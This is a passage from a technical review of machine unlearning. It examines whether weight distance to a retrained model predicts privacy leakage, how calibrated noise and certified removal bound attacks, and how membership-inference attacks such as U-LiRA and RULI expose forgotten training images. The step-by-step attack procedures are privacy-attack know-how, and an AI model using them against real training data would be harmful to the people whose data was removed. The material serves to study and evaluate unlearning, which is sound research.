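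An attacker who knows the retrained weights and the factor 0.001 can subtract those weights, divide the result by 0.001 and recover $(30,40)$ exactly. An attacker who doesn't know the factor still learns the direction $(0.6,0.8)$. If the data were a photograph, the direction would reveal everything except its overall contrast.

A better unlearning method does not help here. If it left only a millionth of the example behind, the distance would fall to 0.00005, but the attacker could still recover the example by dividing by a smaller number. As long as everything is deterministic, recovery fails only when the leftover is so small that rounding destroys it, so no threshold on weight distance above the level of rounding error makes the example safe.

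An attacker could realistically know the retrained weights if the model's training has a unique solution, because anyone with the retain set and the training code can then compute them. A partner hospital that supplied all the other photographs could do this.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the attacker needs even less. The example is a linear regression in which the $i$-th training example has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. If training starts from zero, or penalises large weights, the $i$-th weight is non-zero when that example was in the data and zero when it was not. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to almost nothing brings the model very close to the retrained one, but the weight is still non-zero, which proves that the example was in the data.

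The *gradient residual* is the gradient of the retain-set loss at the unlearned weights. It is zero at the exact minimum, and anyone with the retain set can compute it. Guo and colleagues warn that, in general, making its norm small is not enough, because its direction may still leak information about the removed example. In the two-weight case, if the retain-set loss is $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, the gradient residual is $(0.03,0.04)$, which is the leaking vector itself.

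The warning carries over to weight distance because, in convex models, weight distance is closely related to the gradient residual. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, the weight distance is at most the norm of the gradient residual divided by $\mu$. Zhao and colleagues use this relation to bound the distance to the retrained model without retraining. For such models, this removes one practical objection to the metric, the computation it requires, but it does not solve the direction problem.

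### What noise changes

Now suppose the clinic adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight before release, and would have done the same to a retrained model. The attacker sees one noisy point and has to decide which of two centres it came from. The relevant measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, it is

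$$\text{TV}=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In a game in which a fair coin decides between the unlearned and the retrained model, the best possible accuracy is $(1+\text{TV})/2$.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy et al., 2025) treats the attack as a hypothesis test to look beyond average accuracy. It describes the attack by a *trade-off function*, which gives the lowest achievable false-negative rate for each false-positive rate. In the Gaussian case, the best true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+d/\sigma)$. For the two-weight example with $d=0.05$, these formulas give the following.

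| | No noise | $\sigma=0.05$ | $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.383 | 0.040 |
| Best accuracy against a fair coin | 100% | 69% | 52% |
| Best true-positive rate at 1% false positives | 100% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| Best true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 100% | 1.8% | 0.14% |
| Typical error in each recovered coordinate of (30, 40) | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Typical weight distance between the two released models | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

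The recovered coordinates become useless because dividing by 0.001 magnifies the noise a thousandfold along with the leftover.

Total variation distance limits much more than this guessing game. An attack is a procedure that takes the released weights and either succeeds or fails, so its chance of success against the unlearned model can exceed its chance against the retrained model by at most TV. This limit, which puts a number on premise 2, holds whether the procedure infers membership, extracts a photograph or begins by training the network further, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. If an extraction attack works on the retrained model 30% of the time, then with $\sigma=0.5$ it works on the unlearned model at most 34% of the time.

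The limit assumes that the attacker sees one released model and nothing else that depends on the forgotten data. It doesn't cover an attacker who kept the original network or who collects many releases of the same weights. Averaging 100 copies, each with fresh noise, would reduce a $\sigma$ of 0.5 to an effective 0.05.

The last row of the table shows a problem with using weight distance as a metric. Noise increases the distance between the two released models twentyfold but weakens every attack. An auditor who ranked the three versions by weight distance would prefer the one without noise, which is the only one that lets an attacker recover the point $(30,40)$ exactly.

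Hiding the same distance also takes more total noise in a larger model. Total variation depends only on $d/\sigma$, however many weights there are, but noise in $p$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$. With $\sigma=0.5$, hiding a distance of 0.05 takes noise of length about 0.7 for two weights and 500 for a million. In the larger model, nearly all of this noise lies in directions unrelated to the patient. The clinic could use far less by adding noise only along the leftover, but the line along which the noise varied would then reveal the direction of her photograph.

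### The bound on density height in *Unrolling SGD*

The theoretical case that Thudi and colleagues make for weight distance also relies on randomness, but theirs arises during training. They consider SGD that uses one example per step, runs for $m$ epochs and always starts from the same initial weights $w_0$. For a data order $I$, training ends at $w_I+g$, where $w_I$ is fixed and $g$ is random noise of the kind that rounding produces. Its paired retraining run ends at $w_{I'}+g$, where $I'$ is the same order without the forgotten example. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the probability densities of the final weights with and without the forgotten example, taken over all orders. Their Lemma 1 states that, if the density for each single order has Lipschitz constant $L$,

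$$\sup_w\,\lvert P(w)-P'(w)\rvert\;\le\; L\cdot\operatorname{avg}_I\lVert w_I-w_{I'}\rVert_2 .$$

Corollary 1 applies the same reasoning to the unlearned model. If the unlearning method adds an update $u_I$ to the final weights, and $P''$ is the density of the result, then

$$\sup_w\,\lvert P''(w)-P'(w)\rvert\;\le\; L\,v,\qquad v=\operatorname{avg}_I\lVert w_I+u_I-w_{I'}\rVert_2 .$$

Here $v$ is the weight distance averaged over paired runs, so a small average distance forces the two densities to have similar heights everywhere.

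Both results assume that the noise depends only on the number of steps and that dropping one step per epoch does not change it. The corollary also requires the update to depend only on $w_0$ and the data order. Single gradient unlearning meets this condition, but gradient ascent from the final weights does not, because those weights already contain the noise. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that, because of their assumptions about the noise, they cannot derive a strict guarantee like that of differential privacy, the source of the definition with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

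A deeper problem would survive better assumptions. They suggest that a limit $b$ on the difference in height works like a guarantee with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=b$. But $\delta$ limits probabilities, and a probability is an area under the density. Consider one distribution that is uniform on $[0,100]$ and another that is uniform on $[100,200]$. Each density has a height of 0.01, so the two never differ by more than 0.01. Yet a single draw reveals which distribution it came from, because 37 can come only from the first and 162 only from the second. The total variation distance is 1. (Uniform densities jump at their ends and so are not Lipschitz, but two wide bell curves far apart make the same point.)

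Thudi and colleagues also argue that a limit on the difference in height between two densities implies a limit on every $L^p$ norm of their difference for $p\ge 1$. For $p>1$, the implied limit shrinks as the difference in height shrinks. For $p=1$, the argument shows only that the norm is at most 2, which is true of any two densities. Of these norms, only the $L^1$ norm, which is twice the total variation distance, limits what an attacker can learn, so the argument gives no useful limit on an attack.

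With many weights, the difference in height between two probability densities is a poor measure of how far apart the distributions are. A Gaussian with $\sigma=0.5$ in 1,000 dimensions has a peak height of $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-500}$, or about $10^{-98}$. The densities of any two such Gaussians therefore differ by no more than that at any point, however far apart their centres are.

The idea of pairing the runs is still useful. If the training noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging the total variation distance over the pairs gives

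$$\text{TV}\;\le\;\frac{v}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\approx\;0.4\,\frac{v}{\sigma},$$

which does limit attacks. But it depends on the ratio of weight distance to noise, and the noise from rounding is small. With $v=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.001$, the right-hand side is 20, which is no limit at all for a quantity that never exceeds 1. An owner who wants protection has to add noise deliberately and in the right amount.

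### Certified unlearning in linear models

Certified unlearning uses a small distance to limit what any attack can learn. The owner proves an upper limit on how far the weights can be from the retrained weights after a low-compute update, then adds enough noise to hide an error of that size. Guo and colleagues' *$\varepsilon$-certified removal* is the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition of unlearning with $\delta=0$, and their relaxed version allows a positive $\delta$.

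The parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how well any attack can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. At a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the attack's true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a tiny $\delta$, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives correctly identifies at most about 2.7% of the unlearned models. With $\varepsilon=5$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 148, so the bound at the same false-positive rate exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

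Guo and colleagues' mechanism applies to linear models trained with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, such as regularised logistic regression.

1. Before training, the owner draws a secret random vector $b$ and adds the term $b\cdot w$ to the loss. The model is then the exact minimum of this slightly tilted loss.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the owner takes one *Newton step*. This means computing the removed example's contribution $\Delta$ to the gradient and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the retain-set loss, and then moving the weights by $H^{-1}\Delta$. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the step would land on the retrained minimum.
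3. The owner computes an upper limit $\varepsilon'$ on the norm of the gradient residual that remains, and checks that $b$ was random enough to hide it.

Call the residual $u$. The unlearned weights exactly minimize the retain-set loss tilted by $b-u$ rather than $b$, so retraining on the retained data would have produced the same weights if the random draw had been $b-u$. If draws that differ by no more than $\varepsilon'$ are almost equally likely, the tilt hides the residual, because an attacker who sees the weights can hardly tell an imperfect removal from a perfect one with a different draw. Guo and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with standard deviation $c\,\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ in each component of $b$ gives $\delta=1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}$. A $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ requires $c\approx 4.9$.

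For logistic regression on inputs of norm at most 1, Guo and colleagues' general limit on the residual becomes $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. If the clinic used such a model on its 20,000 photographs with $\lambda=0.01$, deleting one photograph would leave a residual of at most 0.5 and a weight distance of at most $0.5/(0.01\times 19{,}999)\approx 0.0025$. Certifying the removal with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ would require each component of $b$ to have a standard deviation of about 2.4. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda=0.001$, the limit on the residual and the required noise are both a hundred times larger. Guo and colleagues note that the general limit can be too loose for small datasets, and derive a tighter one from the data. In least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the residual is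 zero and the removal is exact without any noise.

Errors add up over successive removals, so after $T$ of them the residual may be $T$ times as large. Eventually the original draw of $b$ no longer provides enough protection, and the owner has to retrain.

A certificate also depends on the limit on the error behind it. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that Newton-based methods lose their approximation guarantee when the forget set is not a random sample of the data. Real requests tend not to be random, as when the patients of one hospital withdraw together. Zhao and colleagues point out that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas the owner releases rounded numbers. They stress-tested a service that handled a long series of deletions. Checking only that the model solved the service's stored equations let through nearly all of the models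 that were too far from the retrained one, because the stored equations had drifted from the true ones.

The type of noise also matters. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, study models with about as many weights as training examples. They aim for a guarantee with $\delta=0$ in the usual sense, which requires noise whose average length grows in proportion to the number of weights. In a model with a million weights, hiding a distance of 0.05 at $\varepsilon=1$ requires noise with an average length of 50,000. Gaussian noise with $\delta=10^{-5}$ needs a length of only about 240. Under the stricter guarantee, Zou and colleagues found that a single Newton step leaves too large an error to hide without spoiling the predictions, even when the owner removes only one example, but that two steps are enough. Pandey and colleagues, who include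 several of the same researchers, later showed that one step is enough if the guarantee is based on the Gaussian trade-off function. They attribute the extra step to the earlier definition, which fits badly with how noise behaves in high dimensions.

### The price in neural networks

A certificate alone is easy to get. The clinic could discard its network and release random weights, which contain nothing about any patient and are certified with $\varepsilon=0$ against an equally random reference. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) notes that any training algorithm satisfies the definition if enough noise is added. It therefore also requires the unlearned model to lie close to the exact minimum of the retain-set loss. This requirement keeps the model useful, while the noise provides the privacy.

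For neural networks, the hard part is keeping the model useful, because they have no unique minimum from which to measure the error of a Newton step. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by assuming nothing about the loss. Their method first scales down the original weights if their norm exceeds a set maximum. It then fine-tunes the network on the retain set, limiting the norm of each gradient, shrinking the weights slightly and adding Gaussian noise at every step. Because these steps never use the forget set, they can only make a network that started from the original weights harder to distinguish from one that started from retrained weights. Once the two are hard enough to distinguish to meet the certificate, ordinary fine-tuning without noise restores the accuracy. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because it also uses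 only the retain set.

They certified the removal of a random 10% of the data with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, on networks with about 4,000 weights for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 run they show in detail, thirty noisy steps cut the accuracy to almost zero, but after about one epoch of fine-tuning it was higher than that of a network training from scratch. Their method reached 40% accuracy in 10 epochs, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% in 23 or 24 epochs, compared with 30. They also tested a larger model, a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images with a new three-layer classifier on top. Only the classifier had been trained on the private data, so they applied unlearning only to that part. Their method reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs instead of 34.

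Koloskova and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to useful information that survives the noise. The settings of the run make this doubtful. The original weights had a norm of at most 20, while the noise added at each step, with $\sigma=0.25$ in each of 20,000 weights, had a norm of about 35. The shrinkage also halved the weights at each step, so after thirty steps the direct contribution of the original weights had fallen to about a billionth of its initial size. The resulting weights were close to a fresh random start, and part of the advantage over retraining may come from their scale, which may have happened to suit training better.

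Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general argument that supports the same conclusion. The guarantee of Koloskova and colleagues holds for any two starting points within the maximum norm, including a random one. Noisy fine-tuning from random weights must therefore end up nearly as accurate as noisy fine-tuning from the trained network. If the method reached high accuracy in far fewer steps than retraining, running it from random weights would be a faster way to train from scratch. So a method with a guarantee this broad cannot both reach high accuracy and take far fewer steps than the fastest available retraining.

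When Dolgova and Stich applied standard noisy fine-tuning to a larger network, the vision transformer ViT-Tiny, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and was still below 20% after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to the length of the noise vector, which grows with the square root of the number of weights and overwhelms the gradients.

To remedy this, they split the space of weights into perpendicular blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so that with four blocks each step disturbs the network half as much. They also set the noise according to the distance between the original model and its retrained counterpart, because the certificate needs to cover only those two rather than every possible starting point. When they deleted a whole class from CIFAR-10, the resulting model scored 83.4% on test images and took 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% and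 46 minutes for retraining.

The weak point is the distance itself, which Dolgova and Stich estimate from ten pairs of training runs with matched seeds and data order. The certificate is conditional on that estimate, and ten pairs are too few to tell us much about rare cases. Even if the distance stayed below the chosen limit in all ten, the data would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a limit that fails in a quarter of all runs. A $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ means little next to that uncertainty. Dolgova and Stich treat the limit as an assumption and show how to recompute the privacy parameters for a finished run if the limit later proves too low.

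An alternative is to train with differential privacy from the start, which limits the influence of each example and so leaves little to unlearn. Koloskova and colleagues compared this with their own method in the ResNet-18 set-up. On CIFAR-100, differentially private training never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even at $\varepsilon=50$, which is too high to give a meaningful guarantee.

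All of these certificates are relative to retraining. Dolgova and Stich state that "certified" means closeness to a reference that used only the retain set, not that the model has passed any particular attack. In their work and that of Koloskova and colleagues, the reference is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. Guo and colleagues go further and describe certified removal as a guarantee that membership inference fails on the removed data. That follows only if premise 3 also holds, because even with a perfect certificate, the unlearned model can reveal as much about the patient as a retrained one does.

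## Measured links between weight distance and membership inference

Most unlearning methods add no calibrated noise and have no certificate, so nobody can calculate how much an attacker gains from the remaining weight distance. For these methods, premise 2 has to be tested by experiment. A researcher can unlearn many models, measure how far each is from its retrained counterpart, attack all of them, and check whether the closer ones leak about as much as the retrained ones.

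### The 27 triplets

Thudi and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Unrolling SGD* (2021). They built 27 triplets, each with an original model, a model retrained without one example, and a model that had unlearned that example. The models were ResNet-18 and VGG-19, another standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The triplets differed in amount of training, minibatch size, learning rate and other settings.

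Thudi and colleagues unlearned with *amnesiac machine learning*, in which the model's owner logs the weight updates during training and, after a deletion request, reverses every update whose minibatch contained the example to be deleted. They chose this method because its inventors had evaluated it using membership inference.

For each triplet, they compared the weight distance with a "privacy risk score", an estimate of the probability that the example was in the training data. They trained one shadow model on half of the training set, so they knew which images it had trained on (members) and which it had not (non-members). For each class, they sorted the shadow model's errors on both groups into bins. Suppose the error on the patient's photograph falls in a bin that holds 3% of the members and 1% of the non-members. If the photograph was equally likely beforehand to be a member or a non-member,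 its score is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 75%.

The correlation between weight distance and this score was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. If anything, models further from the retrained weights received slightly lower risk scores. Thudi and colleagues concluded that the two had no monotonic relation, but left open whether one might appear if the model, loss or training algorithm were restricted.

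With so few triplets, the correlations are imprecise. Even if each were computed from all 27, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about −0.60 to 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and from −0.40 to 0.36 for CIFAR-100. These intervals exclude a strong positive correlation, such as the 0.9 reported between weight distance and unlearning error, but not a weak one.

Weight distance was therefore a poor predictor of this risk score. But the experiment may not test premise 2, which concerns the difference in leakage between the unlearned model and the retrained one, because Thudi and colleagues scored only the unlearned model. A retrained network that never trained on a routine photograph may still give it a high risk score because the network handles such photographs well. An unlearned network very close to the retrained one would give it the same high score. Premise 2 predicts this result, but the correlation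 counts it as a small distance paired with a high risk. Thudi and colleagues knew that a membership attack can wrongly flag a retrained model. To test the premise, they would have needed to correlate weight distance with the gap between the two models' scores.

Other features of the design could also have hidden a relation. Each triplet supplied the score of only one forgotten example, and some images are much easier to flag than others, so much of the variation may have come from the choice of image. The training settings also affect both weight distance and membership scores. Longer training increases the distance, as their other experiments found, and fits the training data more closely, which tends to make membership easier to infer. A learning rate that speeds up training could do the same. These effects could produce a correlation even if distance has no influence, or hide an influence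 that exists.

The results also do not contradict the bound on density height. Thudi and colleagues say that the bound does not apply to amnesiac unlearning, which uses gradients from the middle of training.

In a second experiment, Thudi and colleagues used only their own single gradient unlearning and varied the strength of the training penalty that reduces weight distance. Without the penalty, unlearning cut the risk score roughly in half. The penalty lowered the score further on average, but the rank correlations between its strength and the score were often weak and changed sign across combinations of network and dataset. So a change in training that greatly reduced weight distance had no consistent effect on this measure of membership risk. This comparison is less confounded than the one across the 27 triplets, but a strong penalty also makes the network much less accurate.

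### An attack for each example

The risk score applies the same rule to every image in a class. This seriously limits the score, because unlearning can make a network less confident about one image than retraining would, and more confident about another.

Suppose the clinic's retrained networks score a routine photograph at 5 and a photograph of a rare lesion at −1, where higher scores mean more confidence in the correct label. Its unlearned networks score them at 4 and 1. No single cut-off separates the unlearned scores from the retrained ones, but an attacker who sets a cut-off for each photograph can tell the two kinds of network apart, using 4.5 for the routine photograph and 0 for the rare lesion.

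Hayes and colleagues built such an attack, *U-LiRA*, by adapting LiRA to unlearning. To attack the patient's photograph, it works as follows:

1. The attacker draws many training sets that include the photograph and trains a shadow model on each.
2. The attacker applies the clinic's unlearning method to each shadow model to remove the photograph. For comparison, the attacker also trains models on the same sets without it.
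3. The attacker queries both groups with the photograph and records the confidence $p$ in the correct label as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the comparison models.
5. The attacker queries the clinic's network and works out which distribution fits its answer better.

Suppose the log-odds have a mean of 2 for the unlearned shadow models and 3 for the comparison models, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the clinic's network gives the correct label a confidence of 90%, its log-odds are about 2.2. The first normal density is then proportional to $e^{-0.08}\approx 0.92$ and the second to $e^{-1.28}\approx 0.28$, so the attacker puts the probability that the clinic unlearned this photograph at $0.92/(0.92+0.28)\approx 77\%$. The unlearning went too far and left the network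 less confident than it would have been without the photograph, and the attacker uses that lower confidence as evidence that the patient's photograph was in the original training data.

In their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. From each network they unlearned 40 forget sets of 200 images, all from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. They compared U-LiRA with the strongest average-case attack they tried, which fits one rule to the whole forget set.

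Before any unlearning, the average-case attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 85% of the time. After unlearning with either *SCRUB* or *$\ell_1$-sparse unlearning*, the average-case attack's accuracy fell below 60%, but U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the average-case attack's. SCRUB pushes the network's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model while holding its other predictions in place. $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning fine-tunes on the retain set while driving many weights towards zero.

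These accuracies give lower bounds on total variation distance (TV). The best possible accuracy is $(1+\text{TV})/2$, so an attack that is right 70% of the time implies a distance of at least 0.4, on average over the images, between the outputs the attacker had to tell apart. Calibrated noise, by contrast, gives an upper bound. A weak attack can give a low bound even when the true distance is large, so its result is easy to mistake for evidence of safety.

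The average-case attack ranked the unlearning methods in much the same order as U-LiRA did, so it may be enough for deciding which of two methods is better, but it was a poor measure of how much any of them leaked.

### One distance, many people

Using U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues also found that unlearning works unevenly, since every method they tested left some of the forgotten images easier to identify than before. Under NegGrad+, which raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the attack's confidence also rose for nearly 70% of the tested images that stayed in the training data. Fine-tuning on those images again is a likely cause.

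Chance also strongly affected the results. In one test, they unlearned the same image in 100 models that differed only in minibatch order. U-LiRA gave the image an average membership probability above 90%, but the probability was below 60% in 20 of the models, and in ten U-LiRA wrongly classified the image as never having been in the training data.

Hayes and colleagues did not measure weight distance in these experiments. They argue against using it as a metric, mainly for the reasons already discussed about choosing a reference model, but their results suggest another problem. Weight distance is one number for the whole model, whereas leakage differs for each of the 200 people in its forget set. If unlearning protects 150 of them better than before and exposes the other 50 more, no single number can describe the risk to both groups. An upper limit on leakage could still hold for everyone,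 but it would have to be high enough to cover the most exposed person.

In the same study, Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Google's PaLM 2, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 of their own. A hundred of the added ones were random strings, a hundred disclosed invented private details such as a salary, and a hundred gave false answers to harmless questions. They then unlearned one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy never dropped below 80%, except on the random strings.

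One method at first succeeded on the random strings, and after two epochs U-LiRA could hardly identify them. By the tenth, U-LiRA did as well as before unlearning started, because the model's error on the strings had grown so large that it stood out. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by no longer unlearning each string once the model's error on it reached the level of models never trained on it. The errors kept growing anyway, probably because unlearning the remaining strings made the model assign low probability to any random string, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

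The two experiments measure slightly different things. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the comparison models had also gone through unlearning, but of other images, so the attack measured privacy leakage as Naderloui and colleagues define it. The PaLM 2 comparison models had never gone through unlearning, so an accuracy of 80% there relates to efficacy, meaning how closely the unlearned model resembles a retrained one, and may reflect only general side effects of the procedure.

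### Testing the people most at risk

Naderloui and colleagues designed their attack, RULI, to test these two questions separately. For each target image, the attacker compares shadow models that unlearned the image with two groups of models that were never trained on it. The comparison with models that unlearned something else measures privacy leakage, and the comparison with models that never unlearned anything measures efficacy. RULI also drops the assumption that responses follow a normal distribution. Hayes and colleagues had warned that unlearning can distort the responses so much that a normal distribution fits them badly.

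The bigger change was the choice of targets. Naderloui and colleagues first ran ordinary LiRA to find 600 "vulnerable" CIFAR-10 images, which the networks had memorised strongly, and 600 "protected" ones. They then tested four unlearning methods on various forget sets. One of the methods, GA+, performs gradient ascent on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The table shows the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would score 1%.

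| Unlearning method | Random images | Vulnerable images, unlearned together with protected ones | Protected images from the same forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.5% | 0% |
| GA+ | 7% | 22.8% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 18.5% | 1.6% |

An auditor who tested only protected images would have approved all four methods. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that mixing protected and vulnerable images makes the vulnerable ones harder to forget. Unlearning averages the gradients of a minibatch, so if most of the images need little correction, the average may be too weak for the few that need a lot.

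In a separate experiment, they hid vulnerable images in a random forget set and gave an average-case attack the same targets as RULI. At a 1% false-positive rate, RULI's true-positive rate was on average 11.88 times the average-case attack's on CIFAR-10 and 9.38 times on CIFAR-100. These ratios are rough because the test used 250 images that the model had never trained on, so 1% is two or three images, and one more or fewer can noticeably change the result. The gap is still far too wide for that alone to explain. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a larger collection of images, the average-case attack caught 1.0% of the hidden images after SCRUB, no better than chance, while RULI caught 10.9%.

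To separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the targets, Naderloui and colleagues changed one at a time, using their own implementation of U-LiRA. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA had a true-positive rate of 1.13% on random images from one class. Switching to vulnerable targets raised the rate to 8.6%, whereas switching the attack to RULI and keeping the original targets raised it only to 1.7%. Making both changes raised it to 11.8%. Earlier tests had missed most of the leakage because they did not focus on vulnerable targets.

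These numbers also depend on how the owner trained the network. In the replication, U-LiRA's accuracy against SCRUB on CIFAR-10 was 53.75%, whereas Hayes and colleagues had reported at least 70% for the same combination. The networks in the original experiment were trained on half the data, without the usual random cropping and flipping, and reached 73% accuracy on new images. Those in the replication reached at least 88%. A network that generalises badly tends to treat its training images very differently from new ones, which makes it easier for an attacker to tell them apart. The two experiments also differed in the number of shadow models and the tuning of SCRUB, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

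On vulnerable images, RULI distinguished the outputs of $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning from those of the comparison models 81.1% of the time, but correctly identified whether an image had been in the training data only 54.4% of the time. For SCRUB the figures were 67.4% and 65.5%. $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning therefore imitated retraining less closely than SCRUB but protected better against membership inference. It set about 60% of the weights to zero in this experiment, which probably also left it further from the retrained weights, although Naderloui and colleagues did not measure this distance.

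This is consistent with premise 2, that nearby models leak about equally, because the premise allows a distant model to leak little. But it counts against using distance as a score, because an auditor who ranked the two methods by their closeness to the retrained model would have recommended the one that leaks more.

Similarity to the retrained model in accuracy was no better a guide to the attack's success. On the mixed forget set, accuracy on the forgotten images differed from retraining by 7.75 percentage points for GA+ and 7.5 for SCRUB. Yet the attack caught 22.8% of the vulnerable images after GA+ and 8.5% after SCRUB.

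The unlearned models also did worse on unusual images that stayed in the training data. The retrained model classified 96% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images in the retain set correctly, while the four unlearned models averaged about 65%. On ordinary test images, the unlearned models trailed it by only one to six percentage points. The differences were thus concentrated in a small group of images, so averaging over all the data would mostly hide them.

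### Giving retraining a score of zero

In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) point out that a retrained model is not guaranteed to resist membership inference better than every unlearned model. An attack on the retrained model may, by chance, mistake images in the forget set for training data more often than other unseen images. If the attack scores 52% on an unlearned model and 55% on the retrained one, an auditor learns little about which has forgotten more. Tu and colleagues also note that a NeurIPS 2023 competition on unlearning had highlighted how unsettled evaluation was.

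Their solution borrows from cryptography. They split a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two of equal size. A challenger trains on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model together with samples that come either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and has to say which. The *advantage* of the adversary is

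$$\frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{\text{splits}}\Pr[\text{answers “forget”}\mid \text{forget samples}]-\sum_{\text{splits}}\Pr[\text{answers “forget”}\mid \text{test samples}]\right|,$$

where the sums run over all $N$ possible splits. Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining.

The proof uses symmetry, pairing each split with another in which the forget and test sets are swapped. Retraining uses only the retain set, which is the same in both splits, so it produces the same distribution of models. Any bias the adversary has about particular images therefore cancels out across the two splits.

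An attack might claim that every photograph of a mole was in the training data and every photograph of a scar was not. If the forget set contains one mole and the test set one scar, the attack is right about both, even against a retrained network that leaks nothing. If the two photographs are swapped, it is wrong about both. Over the two splits, its advantage is $|(1+0)-(0+1)|/2=0$. If an unlearned network does leak, so that the attack also flags the scar whenever it was in the forget set, the leak alone raises the advantage to $|(1+1)-(0+1)|/2=0.5$.

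Tu and colleagues define *unlearning quality* as 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve. Retraining scores 1, and certified unlearning has a provable lower bound on its score. Nobody can compute the score exactly. Even 30 photographs can be split into three groups of ten in more than five trillion ways, each split needs its own training run, and the definition also requires the strongest efficient adversary. They therefore propose an approximation, the SWAP test.

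The 27 triplets lacked this kind of measure, which subtracts whatever the attack would have concluded about a retrained model. A score of zero means only that a retrained model does not reveal which of two randomly chosen groups was the forget set. Patients who ask for deletion are not a random group, and what a retrained model reveals about them is discussed under premise 3.

Attack results can also test a claimed value of $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is negligible, a true-positive rate above $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate disproves the claim. When RULI compared $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning with its stand-in for retraining, its true-positive rate was 23.3% at 1% false positives, which would require an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 23.3\approx 3.1$. This bound is only indicative, because the stand-in had trained on every image in the forget set except the target, and those other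 images may account for part of the difference.

Estimating $\varepsilon$ for one particular photograph requires many models. Suppose an auditor has 128 models that unlearned the photograph and 128 that were retrained without it, and the attack sorts all 256 correctly. With no false positives in 128 trials, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true false positive rate is below about 2.3%. The auditor can therefore show only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.7, even if the photograph is completely exposed.

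### Distances and attack scores side by side

The 2026 tables from SUPREME allow a more direct comparison because Andreou and colleagues measured weight distance and membership inference on the same face-recognition models. All methods started from the same original model and seed, which avoids one weakness of the 27 triplets. The researchers also report the attack's result as a difference from the retrained model, as premise 2 requires.

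Their simple attack measures how uncertain a network is about each image, learns one rule that separates the retain set from new images, and applies that rule to the forget set. The *membership gap* is the share of forget-set images that the attack labels as training data in the unlearned model, minus the same share in the retrained model. The table compares the methods with the smallest and largest weight distances and gives the size of each method's gap, averaged over ten seeds.

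| Network and forget set | Closest method: distance, gap | Farthest method: distance, gap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all photographs of a celebrity | Fine-tuning: 31.5, 0.05 | UNSIR: 32.3, 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, random photographs | Fine-tuning: 37.7, 0.06 | Random labels: 42.1, 0.06 |
| Vision transformer, all photographs of a celebrity | Bad teacher: 34.0, 0.00 | Fine-tuning: 105.3, 0.04 |
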